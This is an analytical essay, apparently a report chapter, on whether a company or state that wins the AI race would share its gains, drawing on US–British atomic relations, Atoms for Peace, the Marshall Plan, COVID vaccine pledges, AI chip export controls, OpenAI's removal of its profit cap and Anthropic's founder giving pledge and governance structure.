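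The statistical evidence is disputed. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the book's tests handled democracy wrongly, and that many of its results disappeared once they corrected this. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues reran the tests and said most of their findings survived. The Gulf monarchies are also an awkward case for the book's theory. The ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar need few supporters, yet their citizens get free health care, secure public jobs and cheap housing. Fear of unrest may be part of the reason. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave each citizen about $3,500 and free basic food for more than a year, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. But oil has also made these states rich enough to be generous to a small number of citizens at little sacrifice, as the abundance argument would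 predict. The migrant workers who make up most of the population get far less.

### Vaccine doses in 2021

By October 2021, rich countries had promised poor ones 1.8 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, which would have cost them very little money. The United States was paying about $7 a dose for vaccines to donate. At that price, the whole promise would have cost about $13 billion, or 0.03% of the G7 countries' output for one year. The guaranteed income would take about twenty times as large a share of the winner's output.

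The People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaigners, counted 261 million doses delivered by that date, or 14% of the total. Britain had delivered less than 10% of its promised 100 million. Many of the remaining doses weren't due until 2022, so these countries were late more often than in breach. COVAX, the international scheme that distributed vaccines to poorer countries, had planned to ship 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped fewer than 1 billion. It didn't get close to 2 billion until the end of 2023.

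The donations were delayed because doses were scarce, and the givers' wealth made little difference. In 2021 nobody could buy many more doses quickly at any price, so a government that gave doses away had to wait longer for its own. Governments wanted to finish vaccinating their own people and then keep a reserve for boosters, and no minister wanted to explain a shortage to voters. The pledge was for a fixed number of doses, and nobody could enforce it.

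Once factories caught up, donors had more doses than they could use, and deliveries rose quickly. The surplus helped them keep their promises, but it also led them to send doses that were about to expire. UNICEF said that poor countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason. The delay did harm. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if every country had met COVAX's goal of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

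A winner that shared only its older AI models would repeat this, because recipients would get what they were promised only after it no longer gave them any advantage.

### Who ends up on the list

We can't learn whether money makes people more or less generous by comparing the rich with the very rich, because giving affects who counts as very rich. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, gave away all $8 billion of it and so dropped off the *Forbes* list. Seven of the original Giving Pledge signers also stopped being billionaires, mainly because they gave so much away. The people left at the top are those who kept their shares while the price rose. The 4.6% figure therefore understates the generosity of everyone who was ever that rich.

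People who already mean to give are more likely to sign a pledge, so if signers give more than other billionaires, the pledge may not be the reason. George Soros never signed, but Fortune (2026) reports that he has given away 76% of his wealth, more than twice Buffett's share at the time. Measuring the pledge's effect on Buffett would require knowing what he would have given without it, and he had already committed in 2006 to giving away his shares.

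The states differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Norway had been a democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, while Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship. Norway may share its oil money because its government needs voters, but it may equally share because Norwegians trust one another, and that trust may also be why their democracy works. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided some of this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, and they found little sign that oil made countries less democratic. If they are right, a windfall mostly leaves a government as it was, and how a future AI winner treats people now would be more useful to know than how rich it will become.

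Outside pressure also helped produce nearly all of this giving. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that tax deductions can return up to 74 cents of every dollar an American billionaire donates. Donors also get good publicity, which is valuable while they have customers to please and laws to influence. An AI winner that no government could tax would pay the full cost of its gifts, and we have no record of what billionaires give when they do that.

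## Case reports: how technological leaders treated promises to share

Knowing how to build an atomic bomb gives a recipient far more power over the giver than vaccines or dollars do. In 1944 the United States promised to keep sharing that knowledge with Britain after the war. Less than two years later it made most such sharing a crime, although answering British engineers' questions would have required almost no resources. This is probably the closest precedent for a state that wins the AI race, because one country had pulled ahead in a technology that could decide wars and nobody could force it to keep its promise.

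### How Britain lost its share of the bomb

Britain was ahead at first in work on the atomic bomb. By the summer of 1941 its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, while American research was moving slowly. In October Roosevelt offered Churchill a joint project, but Churchill took two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade it for a partnership while it still could. But Roosevelt's advisers had already decided that the United States could manage without British help, and by the end of the year Roosevelt had agreed to restrict what the Americans told Britain.

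The Americans changed their minds in 1943, when they found that a few British physicists would be useful after all. That August, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which pooled the two projects and gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb. But according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, the agreement allowed information about large plants to pass only under special arrangements and let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain got after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled a note that went further, promising "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

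Roosevelt died the following April, and nobody in Washington could find the American copy of the note. Somebody had filed it among naval papers, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, referred to boiler tubes. In July 1945 Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* so that American officials could read what Roosevelt had promised.

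In November 1945 Truman made his own promise, agreeing with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada on "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with a reactor to make plutonium, he answered that those words covered only basic science. In his account of the exchange, Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, he argues that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged America to supply plant designs after the war. He was right about Quebec, but the Hyde Park note is much harder to read that way.

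The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned exchanges with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on weapons data to help a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years. In the Act, Congress also promised to share industrial knowledge on a reciprocal basis as soon as such safeguards could be devised, but it kept the right to decide when that promise fell due. Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had complained that America had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Douglas had told him, correctly, that the law forbade a full exchange, but America had made that law itself.

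The sharing resumed in stages, as Britain again had something to offer.

| Period | What Britain could offer | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1942 | Early research that the Americans had overtaken | Less and less, then nothing |
| 1943–45 | Physicists the bomb project needed | Much of the project, but not its plutonium plants |
| 1946–47 | Little that America lacked, until uranium ran short | Almost nothing |
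| 1948 | Stockpiled uranium ore | Information in nine agreed areas |
| 1958 | A hydrogen bomb and bases within range of Moscow | Weapon designs, a submarine reactor and enriched uranium |

By 1947 the American programme was short of uranium. Britain and the United States had agreed to split new supplies equally, so Britain was stockpiling ore in Lancashire that it couldn't yet use. In January 1948 the United States got most of the ore and an end to the British veto, and offered limited information in return. Arneson admits that even then the United States shared less than Britain would have liked.

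Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In 1958 the US Congress allowed the government to share weapons data, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress themselves, and Britain was the only one. At the first meetings that summer, the Americans described nine of their weapons and the British described seven. The two countries extended their sharing agreement indefinitely in November 2024.

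### Why America broke its word

The most charitable explanation is secrecy, since hardly anyone in Congress knew about the wartime agreements when it passed the 1946 Act. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that he would never have sponsored the Act if he had seen the agreements. But when members of the congressional atomic committee learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, they were furious about the British veto, pressed Truman to get rid of it, and showed no sign of wanting to make up for what Britain had lost.

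Both countries had also changed leaders. Vanberg's experiment suggested that people feel much less bound by somebody else's promise, and Truman may have felt that way about a note that he hadn't signed and his officials couldn't find. But he also narrowed his own promise just over five months after signing it, and Roosevelt had cut Britain off in 1942, only a year after offering it a joint project.

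Fear that the secrets would spread explains more. While Congress was debating the Act, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to Moscow. Four years later, the arrest of another spy, Klaus Fuchs, helped end talks about a new partnership. American officials also worried about plutonium reactors in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. These were serious reasons to hold back, but by 1958 the United States was sharing far more, even though Britain's record on spies had got worse. The Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb by then, so a leak would have done less damage.

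Britain's usefulness to America fits the dates of sharing best. The uranium deal is the clearest evidence, because it came before the Soviet Union had a bomb, when America still had secrets to protect. But America's need for ore got Britain only a little information, and the sharing in 1958 coincided with Britain's new bomb, the shock of Sputnik and a lower risk from leaks. A single case can't show how much each contributed. The way Britain regained access resembles Stafford and Trager's pact, in which a leader shares with a laggard that could otherwise keep racing, but Britain got the secrets after it had worked out many of them for itself.

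### Atoms for Peace

America also made a promise to its main rival. In June 1946 it proposed that an international agency should control atomic energy everywhere. America had nine bombs and would give them up once the agency could reliably inspect everyone else. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to foreign inspectors controlling parts of its economy. The plan would have required the Soviets to open up their country in return for a promise to give up the bombs later, and the talks failed.

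Eisenhower asked for less when he proposed, in the Eisenhower Library's *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency to use in electricity, farming and medicine. They would contribute only what "elementary prudence" permitted, and he expected the early amounts to be small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear material he had described. It did not have a fuel bank until 2019, and that bank held roughly enough uranium for one large reactor.

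The United States shared much more directly, through its own programmes. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the country trained foreign scientists, released hundreds of secret studies, helped build research reactors and soon had agreements with more than two dozen countries. It exported over 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, some of it usable in bombs, to 30 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India alone received more than $93 million in loans and grants between 1954 and 1974.

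Washington offered this help partly because Soviet engineers would soon be able to offer the same, and it feared a propaganda defeat in poorer countries. But it held back anything that looked military. It refused to tell India about the effects of nuclear explosions, and it would not sell a power reactor without inspections, a condition India's atomic chief called "more or less of an insult". The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's presidency. The programme gave other countries useful technology without giving up any of America's lead.

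Inspection made this tolerable because it offered some warning if a recipient misused what it got. Recipients promised not to make weapons, and were normally supposed to keep accounts of their nuclear material and return used fuel, from which they could otherwise have extracted plutonium. But American officials enforced these rules loosely, and other suppliers were even less strict. The United States sold India heavy water for a reactor that Canada supplied, and India used plutonium from that reactor for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. A senior American adviser had predicted in 1955 that India would make weapons if it had plutonium and nobody controlled its use.

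The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this arrangement into a general bargain. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, countries without nuclear weapons would accept inspections, and in return they wanted a right to peaceful nuclear energy, help in using it, and a commitment from the nuclear powers to disarm. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

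The treaty doesn't define "possible", and suppliers have mostly decided for themselves what it means. After India's test they formed a group that agreed to be very cautious about selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, because such plants can make fuel for either reactors or bombs. In 2008 the group allowed nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty. The United States had urged the change because it wanted India as a partner against China. India, like Britain in 1958, got better terms after building the bomb than before.

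The bargain did more than protect the leaders. The Arms Control Association credits ideas and institutions that began with Atoms for Peace with helping to stop weapons programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. A similar bargain for AI would be harder to verify. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors might do better to count chips.

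### The Marshall Plan

The strongest evidence that leaders share willingly is the aid the United States gave western Europe between 1948 and 1951, which came to about $13.3 billion, nearly all of it in grants. It cost a little over 1% of American output a year, about five times the share the country gave in foreign aid in 2024. The guaranteed income would take 0.63% of output in the thousandfold economy, so Americans gave nearly twice that share when they were far poorer than any AI winner would be. The aid went to former enemies as well as allies, and it helped countries whose factories would soon compete with American ones.

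Britain received about $3.2 billion in Marshall Plan aid, more than any other country. During the same years, the United States refused to tell it how to build a plutonium plant, so the refusal was clearly not about saving money. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper even threatened to oppose further economic aid unless Britain gave up part of its uranium and its veto over use of the bomb. He was willing to trade the money for control, which he valued more.

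The Marshall Plan was certainly generous in part, though Americans may also have feared that a poor Europe would turn communist. From 1943 to 1947 the United States had paid for most of the United Nations' relief work, which fed people in Poland and Soviet Ukraine as well as in the West. George Marshall, the Secretary of State, offered his plan to the Soviet Union too, although some of his advisers expected the Soviets to reject the terms. The Soviets did reject them, and made their satellites refuse as well.

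But the timing suggests that fear determined the scale. Europe was already in ruins in 1945, when Truman ended wartime aid within weeks of Japan's surrender. In 1946 he charged Britain 2% interest on a large loan. The much bigger Marshall Plan came after communist parties had become strong in France and Italy, and Congress passed it in the weeks after a communist coup in Prague. Latin America is an even better test, because its people were poorer than most western Europeans and its governments asked for a similar plan in 1948. Marshall told them to look mainly to private investors. If kindness alone had set the amounts, Latin America should have received much more.

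I would not conclude that fear did all the work, and a purely fearful country could have sent weapons instead of wheat.

America sympathized with western Europe and also had a strategic reason to want it stronger, because both faced the Soviet Union. Without such a reason, a leader should hesitate to strengthen others, according to the theory of shifting power. An AI winner with a decisive advantage would face no rival, so it would lack this reason to be generous.

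### Chips for friends and rivals

The United States, the leading country in AI, has so far treated its chips much as it once treated nuclear reactors. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have received none. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before it took effect, and negotiated with countries one at a time instead. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both won approval for large purchases after promising investment and security measures.

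Refusing to sell chips costs the leader money. When the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In August 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the government got 25%, and a rule in January 2026 set out the conditions. Nvidia's newest chips were still not approved for sale, so China was offered only older technology.

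Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that even this is too much. The company wants democracies to have a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028, because it fears the Chinese government would use powerful AI for repression and war. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American models, and more exports of American AI to other countries. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks these will go best if America is far ahead.

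Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so its claims deserve some caution. It has fairly good evidence that the chip controls are having an effect, since executives at leading Chinese laboratories have complained about the shortage of chips. It also reports large gaps in the controls. Chinese companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covers sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the change by May.

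Anthropic's chief executive also made the pledge behind the moon in Alexander's joke. A company can consistently promise money to strangers while keeping powerful technology from a rival, so someone who expects the money shouldn't count on getting the technology. The recommended exports would also serve a strategic purpose by keeping customers from depending on China. Clare and colleagues found the same motive among Trump administration officials, and warn that a country that supplies AI to others can use that supply to pressure them.

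### Who may use the strongest models

Copying an AI model costs very little, and although running one takes scarce chips, a company can charge customers for that. In April 2026 Anthropic nevertheless gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The model could find and combine software flaws by itself, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had similar tools. It offered the partners up to $100 million of free use, so it clearly wasn't limiting access to save computing costs.

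People outside the scheme still benefited. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, which makes everyone who uses Firefox safer. Those users received a finished product that gave them no new power. Giving people finished products is probably the easiest way for an AI winner to share with those it doesn't trust.

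Companies also turn away paying customers. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, and it says that cutting off such customers has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Part of the reason is that a competitor with ordinary access can copy some of a model's capabilities by training its own model on the answers. Refusing customers is easier for a company that doesn't need their money, and an AI winner could turn away a whole country with little effect on its finances.

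### The companies that give their models away

Open-weight releases are the best counterexample. A company that publishes its model's weights lets anyone, including its rivals, download, change and run the model. Meta did this with its Llama models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, under a licence that allowed almost any use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company lost essentially nothing by releasing its models openly and gained respect. His reasoning fits the abundance argument, because a modest wish for respect is enough reason to share when the company gives up so little.

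However, most of the companies that gave the most away were behind. A follower loses little by publishing a model that is not the best, and it gains users, attracts researchers and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices. OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, but two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 without releasing that model's weights. Meta kept the weights of its new Muse Spark model private in April 2026. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also seem to be holding back their best models now.

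Safety may explain some of this. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which matters more as models become more dangerous. But if a company stops publishing its models because they have become too powerful, an AI winner would have the same reason to withhold its own, which would be the most powerful of all. It might still share older models with everyone, and those could be good enough for medicine or education.

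### Allies, neutrals and rivals

| | Allies | Countries outside the rivalry | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic technology, 1946–58 | Little for Britain until it had its own hydrogen bomb | Reactors, fuel and training, with inspections | An offer of joint control, which failed |
| Marshall Plan | About 1% of American output a year | Some aid for neutral Europeans, no similar plan for Latin America | An offer on terms that Moscow rejected |
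| AI chips, 2025–26 | Few restrictions | Sales through negotiated deals | Older chips, for a share of the revenue |
| AI models, 2025–26 | Early access for selected partners | Paid access and open weights | Open weights, and whatever they could copy |

Leaders readily gave allies money, but shared military power only with those who had something to offer in return. Countries outside the rivalry did best when two leaders competed for them, as India did in the 1950s. These countries usually got products and training that the leader could supervise. Rivals got offers they didn't trust, or technology that was no longer the best.

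If one side won the AI race permanently, it would have no rival to outbid and no ally whose uranium or bases it needed. Most of the world would then be roughly where Latin America was in 1948, with real needs and little to bargain with. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the United States would have felt the expense of a second Marshall Plan in 1948, while a winner whose economy had grown a thousandfold would not notice spending that much.

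## Case reports: what AI companies have pledged and what became of it

OpenAI made a promise designed for the possibility that it would become extremely rich. When it set up a commercial arm in 2019, it capped what its first outside investors could earn at 100 times their investment. Profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The nonprofit's mission was to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work better than people.

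Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes earlier statements by OpenAI's leaders about this arrangement. Greg Brockman, its president, expected that a successful OpenAI would far outdo every other company in the value it created, and said that the world would get back nearly all of it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that.

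OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors have about 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

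### What the nonprofit gave up

Matt Levine, a financial columnist, estimated that the old caps would have let investors take at most about $272 billion in total. The table compares the old caps with a plain 26% stake, leaving out the warrant and assuming that under the caps investors would have collected that sum first and the nonprofit would have received everything after it.

| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
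|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion (9%) | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion (73%) | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion (99%) | $8.0 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $368 billion, and worse above that. The journalist Garrison Lovely calculated the figure in the bottom row from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", but thinks most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies above $1 trillion. He also thinks Levine's estimate is too low, and a higher one would reduce what the nonprofit lost.

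The top row is too reassuring, because a company with a market value of $300 billion may end up worth far more or far less. Investors might pay that price for a 1% chance of $30 trillion and a 99% chance of nothing. In that case, the capped arrangement would have given the nonprofit a claim worth $297 billion on average, nearly the whole company, while a 26% stake is worth $78 billion. The more OpenAI's value depended on a small chance of enormous success, the more the nonprofit gave up.

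The warrant could return some of this, but little in the bottom row. It would have to give the Foundation another 73% of the company to match the old arrangement there.

The cap was an unusual pledge because it set the amount that OpenAI's investors would keep and gave away the rest. On the logarithmic assumption, everyone except the nonprofit would have lost 0.10 units of utility under the cap if the total were $300 billion, 1.30 at $1 trillion and 4.73 at $30.9 trillion. With a 26% stake for the nonprofit, they lose 0.30 whatever the total. Since the loss under the cap grew with the total, abundance could never have made this promise a small sacrifice, and its removal isn't evidence against the claim that people keep promises that require almost no sacrifice. It is a reason to be wary of a company's most generous promises. OpenAI's most generous promise was also the one its leaders quoted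 most proudly.

### Why the cap went

In September 2024, reporters learned that Altman wanted to take control of OpenAI away from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI argued later that year that it had to restructure to raise enough capital. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. But Altman hinted in a letter the same day that OpenAI would drop its profit cap. He wrote that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world with many AGI companies.

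Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argued that if competition meant no company would earn trillions, the cap would never affect anybody and investors could have left it alone. Yet investors reportedly pushed to remove it. This is a good objection but perhaps not a complete one, because the chance that OpenAI would become dominant could have fallen a long way since 2019 and still been worth a lot to its shareholders if the possible profits were large enough.

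Altman described the cap as a promise for the case in which one company wins, which is the case that matters for the abundance argument. OpenAI dropped the promise because its leaders now thought that case unlikely. If they are wrong, the promise will not be in force in the only situation it was meant for.

The investors also had some leverage. In its last two funding rounds before the May announcement, OpenAI had reportedly given them the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it didn't restructure by certain dates. Mowshowitz doubts that this was much of a threat, because people who had bought in when the company was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back when it was worth $500 billion. He also points out that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the cap for the old ones, who had already agreed to it. I have not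 seen a convincing answer to his second point.

The cap was probably easy to agree to in 2019, because a hundredfold return seemed remote and an investor gave up little by accepting it. A firm would similarly give up little by signing the Windfall Clause long before any windfall. Six years later the company was worth half a trillion dollars, and the cap had become expensive.

### Theft, or a smaller share of something larger

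Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit lost most of its claim on future profits and received far too little in return. He puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a case could be made for over $500 billion. The higher figure seems too high, because investors then valued the whole company at $500 billion and the nonprofit kept about $130 billion of that. The lower figure is plausible if much of the company's valuation came from a small chance of enormous profits.

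OpenAI argues in its defence that the Foundation will do well if the company does. Fortune quotes its chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company". OpenAI adds that the stake and the warrant together could make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. If the company couldn't have raised enough money under the cap, there might have been no fortune for the nonprofit to claim.

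Whether this defence works depends on how much the cap would have held OpenAI back. A 26% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $260 billion, which is what the nonprofit would have received under the cap from a company worth $532 billion. So if the cap would have kept OpenAI to about half the value it could otherwise reach, the nonprofit lost nothing. For a company that could be worth $30.9 trillion, the cap would need to have reduced that value by nearly three-quarters. I find the halving easier to believe, since a company on its way to $30 trillion would presumably have found somebody willing to lend to it.

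The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and either could have tried to stop the deal in court. Neither did, but they obtained conditions in return:

- The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore profit.
- The nonprofit keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.
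- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of these talks. Mowshowitz is angry about the money but fairly happy with the conditions. He thinks they matter more than the profits if they last, but he doubts they will. Both boards started with the same members, except for the head of the safety committee, and he expects constant pressure on the nonprofit until it gives way. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", because the nonprofit has never visibly imposed its values on the business.

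The promise was therefore not self-enforcing. The nonprofit kept formal control largely because two state officials could have gone to court, and an AI winner with a decisive advantage would have no reason to fear them. Even with those officials watching, the nonprofit lost most of its claim on the largest profits. Although the cap was a legal arrangement, the investors and the nonprofit's own board could agree to remove it without a vote by the public, which was supposed to benefit. The board voted unanimously for removal.

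### A very rich foundation

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. That made it the largest American charity by assets. During 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

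That percentage is a poor guide to the Foundation's intentions, because the Foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended. Its grants have since grown, with $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026 and several hundred million paid out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. But when the cap was removed, the Foundation announced a first commitment of $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. At the 2026 rate, it would take nearly 17 years to approve that much.

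The Foundation can also give its money away slowly. American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the law doesn't class the Foundation as one. If the rule applied, the Foundation would have to give away more than $8 billion a year.

The OpenAI Foundation could also give away everything without losing control of the company. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), two members of a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring explain that the Foundation's power to choose the board comes from a special class of stock, so it could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the directors. They also report that California's attorney general is still investigating OpenAI, so the deal may not be final.

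### Anthropic's founders: 80% of the money and 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, far more than the tenth in Alexander's joke. Anthropic dates the pledge to its founding, when the shares were worth very little. The wish to give seems to be older. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities did the most good. Kaplan later joked about how much "largesse" they had to hand out at the time.

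Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. If utility is logarithmic in wealth, keeping the pledge would lower the founder's utility by ln 5 = 1.61, about 15 times the loss from giving away a tenth. If the founder's satisfaction has a ceiling, the loss would hardly be noticeable, because $4 billion already buys nearly anything one person can use.

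Nobody has kept or broken the pledge yet. Under the terms of the share sale, the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their holdings. Canelakes reports that they haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They repeated the promise in a legal filing in October 2026, but in the same filing Anthropic described it as voluntary and revocable. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at that time, based on the price private investors had last paid, and $112 billion at the price of the public sale in November.

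The founders promised to give up money, but not control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing it made before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The share pays no dividends and belongs to a company that the seven founders own together. Its percentage of the vote stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them that they will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

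According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder keeps a say over the Class F share as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares held at the time of the public sale. The seven founders now own roughly 10% of Anthropic. They would own about 2% after giving away the pledged 80%, and about 0.2% after giving away 98%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

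So the founders have offered most of their wealth but kept their votes, as we should expect if sharing wealth is much easier than sharing control. Their motives needn't be cynical. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous could reasonably keep his votes to stop outside shareholders from pushing the company towards quick profits. But any AI winner who trusts his own judgment might sincerely give the same reason, especially if he means well.

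### The trust that chooses the board

The founders don't have everything their own way. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special share of its own. The founders' 50.1% decides only who fills the remaining seats. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent people with no financial interest in the company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, there are four at present, with a fifth seat empty:

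- Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

On paper this is real power-sharing. Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so trustees who lost confidence in Amodei could choose directors who would replace him. If the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

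But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over after enough of them have left. By the earlier test of whether the winner can take back what it shared, the trust has something between a benefit and a power. The founders can't take it back alone, but they would need only the agreement of the employees, whose jobs and fortunes depend on the same company. The employees might well refuse, particularly if the founders had done something outrageous, which is probably when the trust is most useful.

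None of this gives votes to the people the pledges are supposed to help. The trustees' job is to consider those people's interests, but nobody outside the company elects them.

### What the companies were offering in autumn 2026

Before Anthropic's IPO, the Associated Press looked at how AI companies proposed to share their wealth. Its report, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (ABC News, 2026), says that Anthropic and OpenAI had not decided how their plans would work, how open they would be, or who would choose the recipients. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's announcement but found the subject hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract."

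The terms are clearer for some of the promises than for others.

| Promise | Fixed or proportional | Binding or voluntary | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Proportional, 26% plus the warrant | The Foundation owns the shares | The Foundation's board, under the eye of two attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's first $25 billion | Fixed | An announced commitment | The Foundation's board |
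| Anthropic founders' pledge | Proportional, 80% of their shares | Voluntary and revocable | Each founder |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Proportional, 5% of the company | The shares are in a subsidiary that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board |
| Later additions to the fund | A percentage that can rise with the share price | Voluntary | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic staff donations | Proportional, pledged in shares | Staff choose whether to join, and the company matches them under a written plan | Staff and the company |
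| Anthropic's smaller programmes | Fixed, $400 million in all | Announced commitments | Anthropic |

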